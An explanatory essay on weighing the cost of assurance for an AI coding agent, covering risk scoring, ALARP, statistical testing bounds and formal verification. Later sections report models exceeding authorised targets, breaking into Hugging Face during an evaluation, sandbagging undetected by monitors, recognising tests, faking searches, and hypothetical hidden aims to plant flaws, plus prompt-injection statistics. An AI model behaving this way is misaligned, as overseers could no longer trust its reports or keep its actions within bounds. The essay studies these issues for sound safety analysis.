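The firm calculates its yearly loss by multiplying the loss per failure by the number of failures per year. Suppose the agent carries out 200 tasks a day and introduces an invoice bug in one task out of 10,000. The firm can expect about seven such bugs a year, costing roughly $51,000 in total even if staff find each one within a day. If the firm then gives the agent to five offices with the same workload, the yearly loss rises above $250,000, even though the agent's error rate hasn't changed. Car engineers measure exposure by how often a driving situation occurs, and here it is the number of tasks. A property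 that needed only cheap evidence in a small trial may need better evidence after a wide release.

A deliberate attack can multiply the number of failures much further. A flaw that leaks records in one ordinary task out of a million would cause a leak about once in 14 years at 200 tasks a day. An attacker who finds the wording that triggers it can cause a leak every day. The attacker will also choose the most valuable records, which raises K, and hide the traces, which lengthens the time to detect. The failure rate in ordinary use is therefore a poor guide to the danger when somebody has a reason to break a property. The firm needs to know how hard the flaw is to find and how many people would look for it.

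### What a piece of evidence is worth

The value of assurance is the expected loss it averts minus its cost, so a large expected loss justifies an expensive test only if the test would avert enough of that loss. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 2% chance that its agent has a flaw that would cause a $500,000 leak. An audit would find such a flaw 80% of the time, and the firm could then fix it cheaply. The audit averts an expected loss of 0.02 × 0.8 × $500,000 = $8,000, so it is worth buying at $5,000 but not at $20,000.

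This assumes that the firm would act on what the auditors find. If the managers have already committed to launching on Monday, or to keeping the agent away from the database, whatever the result, the audit averts nothing and the firm loses the fee. Evidence has value only if some possible result would change a decision. That decision can be small, such as whether the agent may read whole records or only the fields it needs.

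The 2% is a guess, but the firm may not need a better one. The $5,000 audit pays for itself if the chance of a flaw is above 1.25%, and the $20,000 audit if it is above 5%. If everyone at the firm agrees that the chance is between 2% and 4%, they should buy the cheaper audit and not the more expensive one, and further study of the exact figure would be wasted. In its guidance on weighing costs and benefits, HSE recommends a similar check called sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst varies the uncertain inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. HSE also warns of "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to delay a decision.

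A made-up failure rate can, however, direct attention to the wrong part of a system. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if the software and its mechanical backup both fail. Part C has a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ and the backup 10⁻². Engineers often assume that the software almost never fails, so they attribute nearly all the failures to C and give it all their attention. But if they can justify only 10⁻² for the software, the software and its backup fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the rate for C. Even a perfect C would then prevent less than a tenth of the failures. Ashmore thinks an estimate within a factor of ten is good enough for decisions like this.

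### Why multiplying scores goes wrong

Manufacturers often have no failure rates or dollar figures when they design a product, so they use scores. In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways a product could fail and rate each from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how likely it is) and detection (how hard it is to catch in advance). They then usually multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and work on the failure with the highest number (Wheeler, 2011, *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*).

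Suppose the software firm rates a leak 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, which gives a risk priority number of 90. It rates curt replies 3, 8 and 5, which gives 120, so it works on curt replies first. Now suppose that a severity of 9 means a loss of $500,000 and a severity of 3 means a loss of $500, while an occurrence of 2 means once in five years and an occurrence of 8 means a hundred times a year. Leaks should then come first, because their expected loss is $100,000 a year, compared with $50,000 a year for curt replies.

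The ratings are ordinal, so they only give an order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as severe. Multiplying the ratings treats them as if they were quantities.

*An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) lists further flaws that simple arithmetic confirms. The scale has large gaps, since the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers, with none between 900 and 1,000. Very different failures can get the same number, as when a deadly failure that seldom happens (10 × 2 × 5) ties with a trivial one that happens constantly (2 × 10 × 5). Small changes also have uneven effects, since raising the occurrence rating by one point adds 100 to the number if the other two ratings are 10, but adds 1 if they are both 1.

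The detection rating can also mislead an AI developer who borrows the method. In a factory, detection means catching the fault before the product reaches a customer, which prevents the harm altogether. If the software firm gave its leak a good detection rating because it monitors outgoing traffic, the risk priority number could fall to a fifth of its previous value, but the loss from a leak would fall by only 7%.

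Wheeler calls all risk priority numbers "nonsense" but thinks that going through the list of failures is better than doing nothing when there are no data. Instead, Wheeler suggests writing the three ratings side by side and sorting by severity first, then occurrence, then detection. This would put the leak ahead of the curt replies. But, as a reader of the article pointed out, it would also always put a failure rated 8, 1 and 1 ahead of one rated 7, 9 and 9.

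According to *FMEA RPN calculator*, a page by the monitoring-equipment vendor Sensemore, the car industry's current handbook replaces the multiplication with a table. Engineers look up the three ratings together, so a good detection score cannot cancel out a high severity. Experts still have to decide what goes in the table, but other people can at least read their judgements and dispute them.

### Shaw's chart and the missing catalogue

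Shaw's July 2026 keynote suggests a simpler way to decide how much confidence a piece of software needs. It places a range of applications on a chart with two axes, the consequences of failure and the degree of automation. Shaw treats greater automation as a lower likelihood that a person will notice a problem and step in. When consequences and automation are both low, "good enough" software is fine, because people can handle mistakes for less than it would cost to prevent them. When both are high, the software has to be as nearly correct as its developers can make it.

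The chart is most useful for following one product over time. Shaw (2021), an essay on the history of programming languages, calls it "creeping automation" when a tool that people once operated by hand gains functions and autonomy until it reaches the critical region without review. This could easily happen to the coding agent. In January it suggests changes and an engineer reads every line. By spring engineers only skim the changes, in summer the agent gets access to the customer database, and by autumn it releases small fixes by itself. No single step looks big enough to justify a new audit, but the evidence from January was about a system that a person checked line by line.

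The chart plots failures by harm and supervision, but not by reversibility. Two failures that do equal harm under equal supervision occupy the same point, even if engineers can undo one in an hour and can never undo the other, so anyone who uses the chart should assess reversibility separately.

Once a developer knows how much confidence a property needs, it must choose a way to get it, and Shaw thinks software engineers are badly equipped for this. They have many assurance techniques but no consistent descriptions that would allow a comparison. The keynote calls for a "field guide", a catalogue that would state for each technique:

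- which properties it can analyse and at what stage of development;
- what information and skill it requires;
- what it costs and how well it copes with large systems;
- how much it covers and how much confidence its results deserve.

Alongside the catalogue, developers would record what they know about each property. Each entry would include a value, its credibility and its source. For customer data, the firm might list the requirement that no data ever leaks, a count of zero leaks in a thousand trial tasks (medium credibility) and one engineer's opinion (low credibility). Readers could then see how far the evidence falls short of the requirement.

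Shaw presents both the catalogue and the method of choosing from it as open problems, so nobody can yet say how well the scheme would work. It would be used to work out either how much confidence a developer can get for a fixed budget or how much it would cost to meet a fixed standard. Whether developers should start from the budget or the standard is an old dispute in safety regulation.

### Expected value or a fixed limit?

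A developer with a fixed budget can rank its properties by the expected loss that each dollar of assurance would prevent, and fund them from the top down. The best argument for this is that any other order prevents less harm for the same money. If $10,000 spent on checking invoices prevents $40,000 of harm, and the same sum spent on preventing leaks prevents $15,000, a firm that chooses the leaks because they sound worse prevents $25,000 less harm. Supporters can also cite HSE, which says fixed limits often force regulators to plan for worst cases that bear little resemblance to reality and to spend far more than the benefits justify.

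Supporters of fixed limits hold that everyone has an unconditional right to a certain level of protection. Suppose that giving the agent access to customer records saves the firm $1 million a year and exposes customers to an expected loss of $600,000. The net gain is $400,000, so the agent would get access under a ranking by expected value. But the same ranking would allow any loss to customers as long as the firm saved more, whereas a fixed limit would cap that loss however much the firm saved. HSE also objects that weighing costs against benefits sets no upper bound on risk.

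Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as unacceptable in all but exceptional cases, whatever the benefits. It treats an industrial accident that could kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE does not usually require further reductions once an individual's risk of death is below 1 in a million a year. Between these limits, companies must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

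A company must take a precaution unless it can show that the sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* traces this rule to a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment in a case against the National Coal Board. It would clearly be disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people. HSE has no formula for cases between these extremes, though its nuclear inspectors have used rules of thumb. A precaution might cost up to twice its benefit when the risk to the public is low, three times for risks to workers, and ten times when the risk to the public is high.

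The rule concerns precautions, but the firm could apply the same presumption to evidence. The $20,000 audit would avert an expected loss of $8,000, so it costs two and a half times its benefit and would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. If the firm must spend up to twice the expected benefit, it may still refuse the audit, but if the factor is three or ten, it has to pay.

In practice this presumption affects decisions more often than the limits do. HSE admits that its limits "rarely bite", because most industries stay far below them. In construction, for example, about one worker in 21,000 died at work in 1999/2000, roughly a twentieth of the maximum rate. The presumption also has drawbacks. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which reviewed British nuclear regulation for the government, found that the way people interpret "reasonably practicable" encourages risk aversion and adds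 expense and delay. The government then promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and to have independent experts examine how the nuclear sector applies HSE's framework, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. HSE said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the framework's principles.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers of advanced AI set a fixed risk tolerance in advance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. The developer would then work out which test results would indicate that much risk, and how effective the safeguards must be if a model reaches them. If the safeguards fall short, development would stop until they improve. Campos and colleagues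 worry that without a fixed limit, the risk will rise as models become more capable and safeguards become less adequate. Ideally a regulator would set the limit, as the US Federal Aviation Administration does by requiring fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

### When the probabilities are guesses

Aviation can check its risk estimates against decades of accident records, but nobody has comparable records of AI models helping people damage power grids. If such an attack would do $10 billion of harm, the expected annual loss is $10 million at a probability of 1 in 1,000 a year and $10,000 at 1 in a million. Two careful experts could easily differ that much, so a ranking by expected loss would put the danger at the top or the bottom depending on which expert the developer asked.

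This objection also applies to fixed limits, because somebody has to estimate the risk to know whether it is above the limit. Campos and colleagues propose breaking each scenario into steps and asking experts about each one. For example, experts might judge which hacking tasks a model would have to master to raise a criminal gang's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by ten percentage points. The developer can then test the model on those tasks. The experts' answers are still opinions, but critics can challenge a particular step instead of arguing about one overall number.

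HSE suggests that under great uncertainty it may be right to give more weight to the consequences than to the likelihood. This makes sense when the consequences are easier to estimate, as they often are. The software firm doesn't know how likely a leak is, but it knows how many customers are in the database and that it could not recover their records. But anyone who can imagine a large enough disaster could then use this reasoning to claim the whole budget, so a developer can fairly ask for a step-by-step account of how the failure would happen before raising the standard of evidence.

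The break-even calculation can also help, because experts then only have to agree on whether the probability of a loss is above or below a threshold. For example, an audit that costs $1 million and has an 80% chance of preventing a $10 billion loss is worthwhile if the probability of that loss is above 1 in 8,000. If the experts cannot agree even on that, the ALARP rule offers a way to decide, since it puts the burden of proof on whoever creates the risk. The developer must pay for the audit unless it can show that the cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, and a guess that the disaster is very unlikely would not be enough.

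## When is testing enough?

Testing can give developers a calculated upper limit on how often a property fails, so they don't have to guess. For moderate failure rates, that limit is often all they need. Confirming a very low rate takes more tests than anyone can run, and for some properties of AI models, even a huge number of tests without a failure doesn't answer the main question.

### What a clean run of tests proves

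Suppose the coding agent leaks customer data in a fraction p of its tasks. One trial task then comes out clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all come out clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is small, this is very close to e^(−pn). To find the highest failure rate that a clean run leaves plausible, testers set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

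If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were any higher, the system would pass all n trials less than one time in 20. For 99% confidence, the limit is 4.6/n.

A thousand clean trials therefore put the agent's leak rate below 0.3%. At 200 tasks a day, that still allows about four leaks a week. A chatbot that passes 10,000 tests without a failure could still fail in 3 of every 10,000 uses, or 30,000 times a day at 100 million daily uses. The true number may be far lower, or even zero, but the tests can't show that.

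The trials also have to be independent. If testers write 100 scenarios and make 100 small variations of each, and the agent treats the variations alike, they have closer to 100 independent trials than 10,000, and the limit is then 3%.

This kind of statistics also requires that testers notice every failure, a condition Ladkin (2015) includes in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*. If the firm's monitoring catches only half of all leaks, the limit doubles. If reviewers spot only one planted flaw in ten, the limit for covert sabotage is ten times higher than the formula gives.

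### How fast the cost grows

Showing that a failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many tests without a failure. Ladkin's table lists the hours needed at 95% confidence for the upper end of each safety integrity level (SIL) band, for functions that run continuously. The last two columns convert the hours into calendar time.

| Target: dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours needed | With one copy running | With 1,000 copies running |
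|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁵ (SIL 1) | 3 × 10⁵ | 34 years | 12 days |
| Below 10⁻⁶ (SIL 2) | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 4 months |
| Below 10⁻⁷ (SIL 3) | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Below 10⁻⁸ (SIL 4) | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years | 34 years |

Aircraft software has to be even more reliable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. Testers would have to run it for about 10¹⁰ hours to expect one failure, which would take more than a million years with one copy or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

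Programmers fix faults as they find them, so a developer might try to predict later reliability from the improvement during testing. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from six experimental programs. For one of them, the trend implied that programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Unlike aircraft makers, AI developers can run thousands of copies of a model at once, but they still have to pay for every test. Suppose the software firm wants to show that its agent leaks in fewer than one task in a million, which is about one leak every 14 years at its present workload. The firm would need three million trials without a leak. At an assumed $1 a trial, these would cost $3 million, while leaks at that rate would cost the firm only about $36,500 a year.

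Functions that people rarely use are much easier to test, because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. A flight-control system handles ten or more inputs a second. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system with the same reliability target received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing would take only 16 days.

The firm's emergency stop is a function of this kind. *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) states that 4,600 demands without a failure are enough to claim, with 99% confidence, that a function fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If the firm can start the agent, press stop and check the result in a minute, the test takes 77 hours. The testers would have to interrupt the agent during every kind of work it does in practice, because it must halt whatever it is doing. Lowering the limit to one failure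 in 10,000 demands raises the number of tests to 46,000, and engineers ran a test of that size on the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain.

### What earlier evidence can add

Testers know something about a system before they test it. For example, they may know that its developer has a good record with similar products or worked with unusual care. In 1993, software reliability specialists Littlewood and Strigini examined how much such knowledge can add to the evidence from a failure-free test run.

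If a system has run for t₀ hours without failure, and there is no other evidence in its favour, it has only an even chance of running for another t₀ hours. This assumes that testers begin by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, which makes the chance of surviving t more hours t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 91% chance of surviving the next 100 hours but only a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000.

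In the simplest version of the calculation, good earlier evidence counts as b extra hours of testing without failure. After t₀ failure-free hours of actual testing, the chance of no failure in the next t hours is (t₀ + b)/(t₀ + b + t). For 99% confidence in the next 1,000 hours, t₀ + b must be 99,000. If the developer has tested for 1,000 hours, the earlier evidence has to count as the other 98,000. Nearly all the confidence then comes from what the developer believed before the test, so a reviewer should spend most of the review on that belief.

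Littlewood doubts that a good development process can supply so much. Little has been published on how reliable software from a given process is in use, and an average over many products would not establish the reliability of any one of them. When experts assessed the Sizewell B software, they combined evidence about its development, testing and static analysis. They concluded that the evidence supported a rate of one failure in 1,000 demands, which turned out to be enough for the plant, but not the original target of one in 10,000.

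Changes to the software weaken earlier evidence further. A correction can introduce a new fault, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical systems, Littlewood cautiously advises treating the corrected program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last fix. By that standard, the software firm would have to start counting again whenever the AI company updates the model.

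### When testers can try every case

Testers don't need statistics if they can check every possible input. Permission rules are a good candidate for this kind of testing. Suppose the firm uses ordinary code to decide whether the agent may carry out an action, based on 12 staff roles, 8 types of action, 50 database tables and whether an engineer has approved the request. There are 12 × 8 × 50 × 2 = 9,600 cases, and a computer can run them all in seconds. Somebody still has to specify the right answer for each case, which will probably take longer than running the test.

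The list of inputs must also be complete. Ladkin describes a developer who had tried to keep a program from depending on satellite navigation signals and assured assessors that it did not. The assessors switched on a signal jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. Testing every listed input would have missed this dependence.

The same approach won't work for a language model because there are too many possible inputs. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, different 20-token prompts, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. A coding agent may process many thousands of tokens before it acts.

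Even trying every prompt once would not be exhaustive, because a model usually chooses its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small models with public weights. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most predictable answer, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each.

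### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Since 2025, researchers have developed ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from far fewer tests than the 3/n rule requires. These methods need fewer tests because they use more information than whether each test passed.

Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a given prompt. They alter the model's internal activity so that it refuses less often, collect answers from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. For example, if the unsafe version gives a certain harmful answer one time in 10 and the original gives it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failures. The method requires access to the model's weights, and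 the researchers tested it only on single exchanges with small models.

The same experiments are a reason to be cautious about relying on any single prompt. The researchers had another model reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request about demeaning someone because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the worst rewording. The first figure is too small to check by ordinary sampling, but shifts of several orders of magnitude were common.

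*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) extrapolates from a small set of prompts to a much larger one. The method estimates the chance that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, then fits a curve to the ten highest values. If the worst of 100 prompts produces the behaviour with probability 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴, the exponent has halved, and the method predicts that it will halve again with each further tenfold increase in prompts. The worst of 10,000 prompts would then produce the behaviour one time in 100, and the worst of 100,000 one time in ten.

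Jones and colleagues tested this mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is about the accuracy Ashmore considered good enough for deciding where to direct effort. In most of these experiments, however, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes less computation than measuring the chance that it would produce any useful instructions. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source.

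In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tried to forecast how often a new model would fail in real use. They took past ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then counted the bad replies. After release, the researchers compared the forecasts with the actual failure rates.

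Among behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. In the cases where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual tests on deliberately difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual tests. But for GPT-5.4, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. The simulation was more useful when rates changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

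The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to reduce. Limited sample size is harder to overcome. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 90% chance of missing it.

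### When tests differ from use

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, and a small difference can invalidate them. Ladkin gives the example of software with a hidden maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. The records from earlier users don't contain that combination, so the software looks reliable. A new customer whose equipment occasionally produces the combination will see the software fail, even though all the other inputs match the records.

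Attackers look for inputs like this on purpose. In an indirect prompt injection, they hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of these attacks in an internal test, up from 96.23%. If every attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, an attacker would have even odds of succeeding within about 330 attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since an attacker who finds wording that works can use it again. The test result is good evidence of improvement, but it doesn't measure how often a determined attacker would get the software firm's customer records.

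A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. OpenAI acknowledges that this has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment tests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The model also reasoned about how people would grade or monitor it in 62% to 76% of samples from alignment tests, but in only 0.12% of real conversations.

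A model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, though recognition alone does not prove that it does. Simulated deployment reduces this problem, since all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rates in real use.

Realistic simulations are harder to build for an agent that uses tools. Testers cannot let an unreleased agent act on live systems, because it could do the harm they want to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, and gave it the original code and records of earlier tool use. A judge model then mistook the simulated version for the real one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Without the code and records, it did so 11.6% of the time.

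A clean test result for GPT-6 Astra shows how these problems combine. OpenAI built the test after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. A drop that large is unlikely to be chance. But zero failures in 100 independent trials would still allow a failure rate of 3%, and zero in 3,000 would allow 0.1%. Even those limits apply only if Astra behaves the same way outside the test. OpenAI similarly warns in the system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

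The company also found that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing, a behaviour known as sandbagging. Researchers had told the model to evade the monitors, so the finding shows that it can sandbag undetected, but not that it tends to sandbag. Still, the news outlet Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably be unable to catch the model if it tried to sandbag covertly. A low score on a test of dangerous skills is therefore weaker evidence that a model lacks those skills than a high score is that it has them.

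### Can tests show that something is absent?

One success proves that a model can do something, but no number of failures proves that it can't. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) extend this point in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They argue that behavioural evaluations, which look only at what a model outputs or does, are sufficient for measuring bias, robustness against specified inputs and the presence of a capability. They consider these evaluations insufficient for showing that something is absent, such as a hidden objective. A model that hides an objective throughout testing would produce the same test results as a model that never had one.

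Seth and Sankarapu reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents to see whether regulators ask for more than tests can deliver. For each document, they compared the model access its evidence would require with the access independent evaluators normally get. They rated 16 documents as partly checkable and three as not checkable with the access evaluators have today. They placed Singapore's AI Verify scheme between fully and partly checkable because it concentrates on specific, measurable properties. They did not rate the remaining document, a United Nations resolution.

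Seth and Sankarapu also find that outside evaluators mostly supply behavioural evidence. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested more than 30 advanced models in 2024 and 2025, but its reports do not typically include internal evidence that others could reproduce and connect to a specific legal claim.

The review is suggestive, but its ratings depend heavily on interpretation. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts. They rate California's SB 53 as uncheckable because they infer that a meaningful risk report would have to rule out hidden objectives. As they describe it, the law explicitly requires only a report on catastrophic risks and prompt notice of serious incidents. They concede that regulators often choose to check a developer's process because they cannot verify the outcome.

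The central argument is stronger than the review, but it does not rule out probabilistic evidence from tests. Suppose the software firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent has a hidden aim of planting flaws. If an agent with that aim would reveal it in a fraction s of tests, and an honest agent would never appear to have it, then n clean tests multiply the odds of a hidden aim by (1 − s)ⁿ. If s is one in 100, 300 clean tests reduce the chance from 1% to about 0.05%, but if s is one in a million, the chance stays at almost exactly 1%. If the agent never reveals its aim, s is zero and no amount of testing helps.

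Clean tests can therefore support a claim that a model has no hidden aim, but only as far as the firm can justify its value for s, which it cannot get from the clean tests. Researchers could estimate s by deliberately giving models a hidden aim and counting how often the tests expose it. A naturally arising aim might be harder to expose, so the estimate would need a wide margin. Evidence from the model's internals might also help, if it can reveal an aim that does not show in behaviour.

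Seth and Sankarapu respond to the probabilistic view by arguing that behavioural tests can bound a model's outputs in the test environment but not what is inside the model. They add that aviation can rely on statistical bounds partly because physics restricts the conditions an aircraft will meet. Both points are fair, but Seth and Sankarapu also say they would substantially revise their position if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release using behavioural tests alone. That makes the value of such tests an empirical question, whereas a purely logical objection would hold whatever experiments found.

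The firm could avoid some of the difficulty by checking the agent's real work, which gives the agent no artificial test to recognise. Suppose reviewers examine 3,000 randomly chosen changes, would catch half of any planted flaws, and find none. They can then be 95% confident that the rate of sabotage is below 3/(3,000 × 0.5), or one change in 500. At 200 changes a day, there could still be nearly three planted flaws a week, and an agent waiting for an unusually valuable target might plant none until after the review.

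## What can be proved, and can a small proved part let the rest stay heuristic?

Tests and reviews of sampled work can miss the one change that matters. A formal proof covers every case that its description of the system allows, including cases nobody thought of, so it suits properties for which even one failure is unacceptable. But proofs are expensive, and nobody can yet prove much about a large language model. When safety engineers cannot fully check a component, they often add a guard, a small separate component that checks or blocks the larger one's actions. If the guard is simple enough to prove correct, the rest of the system may need much less evidence.

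### What a proof needs and what it leaves open

Suppose the software firm sends all of its coding agent's network traffic through a short program. The program looks up each message's destination in a list of approved addresses, sends the message if the address is there, and refuses otherwise. The firm wants a proof that no message goes to an unlisted address.

The proof needs a mathematical model of what each instruction in the program does and a specification, such as "for every message, if the program sends it, then its destination is on the list". It also needs a checker, usually another program, to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The argument covers the program's only two paths. The program either sends nothing, which cannot break the rule, or sends the message having just found its destination on the list. The property therefore holds for every possible message.

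The proof stays valid if an employee adds the wrong address to the list, but customer records may then go to that address. The proof also doesn't cover a second network connection that the model leaves out. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, separates whether the checker is sound from whether the formal specification captures what people wanted, two questions that are easy to confuse. An engineer's approval of a specification records a decision but doesn't prove that the specification is right.

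According to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025), no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that the system met its safety requirements. Aircraft makers achieved this mainly with code reviews, static analysis and tests, and used very little formal proof. Investigators have instead traced failures to the requirements themselves, such as those for the 737 MAX, which did not deal with the danger of a single faulty sensor.

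The aviation evidence supports spending more on requirements, but it doesn't justify skipping verification. Even if aviation has already solved the problem that proof addresses by other means, those means are also slow and expensive, and AI developers have no comparable record.

### The price of a proved kernel

The best-known price comes from seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel is the core program that decides which other programs may use which memory and devices. Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*, a page by the research group that built seL4, gives the figures for the first complete proof in 2009:

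| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Kernel code | 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly |
| Code covered by the proof | 7,500 lines of C |
| Proof, written by hand and checked by machine | 200,000 lines |
| Total work, including design and new tools | about 25 person-years |

The proof has about 27 lines for each line of verified code. A later, more detailed count attributed 2.2 person-years to building the kernel and 20.5 to the proof, including nine for tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The total cost was about $3.1 million, or $362 per line of code. The team estimated that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line now that the tools exist. Trustworthy Systems cites a rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for conventional certification at a high security level, which would give less assurance. Most commercial software is never certified this way, so proof would still be a large extra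 cost for most developers.

Testing and early use had revealed 16 bugs in seL4's C code before the main verification work began, and the verification revealed another 144. Many were simple typing errors, but some could have crashed the kernel or opened security holes. The early testing was not extensive, so the comparison probably overstates proof's advantage over testing. CompCert provides better evidence. It is a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run, and it has a similar proof. The seL4 project's website quotes researchers who used about six years of computer time to look for cases in which CompCert produced wrong code. As of early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could not find such errors.

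The effort a proof takes also depends on what the team has already proved. Once the seL4 team had linked the code to a simpler description of the kernel, it could prove further properties from that description. Proving that programs cannot alter data without permission and cannot gain authority beyond a stated limit took only 7.4 person-months. Changes to the code require further proof work. A programmer could make a small optimisation in a day, but proving it correct took another two or three days, and one large optimisation needed five months of proof work.

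At $127 per line, a 1,000-line guard for the coding agent would cost $127,000. The firm would not pay that to avert a 2% chance of a $500,000 leak, which is an expected loss of $10,000. But if a supplier sold the same guard to 100 firms, each firm's share would be $1,270. Proof is therefore most attractive for components that many people use and developers seldom change, so a frequently retrained language model is a poor candidate.

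### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

A trained neural network is a mathematical function, so in principle people can prove things about it. For example, a tiny network might take one input, x, between −1 and 1. One internal unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Another outputs −x when x is negative and 0 otherwise. The network adds the two results, and we want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5.

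A verifier, which is a program that searches for such proofs, might start by bounding each unit's output between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This is inconclusive because it ignores that the two units are never active together. The verifier then splits the inputs into two cases. If x is between 0 and 1, the second unit outputs 0 and the sum is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs 0 and the sum is again at most 1. These cases cover every input, so the property holds.

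Many of the leading tools combine bounding and splitting in this way. Splitting takes the most computation, because each unit that might be active or inactive can double the number of cases. Fifty such units could produce about 10¹⁵ cases. Tighter bounds rule out most of these cases, and much of the research is on finding such bounds.

Researchers compare their tools at an annual competition. The 2025 round had eight teams and 25 sets of problems, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next year, eleven teams entered 13 tools, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. There were 30 sets containing 3,618 problems, including these:

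| What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove or disprove |
|---|---|---|
| Steers a simulated drone | 275 | The drone remains stable within a given region |
| Predicts how long an aircraft part will last | 60,000 to 262,000 | The prediction stays within an expected range for certain sensor readings |
| Suggests settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Any breach of the grid's limits stays within a tolerance |
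| Classifies small pictures, using a transformer | about 70,000 | The label stays the same if every colour value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Classifies photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same if selected pixels change |

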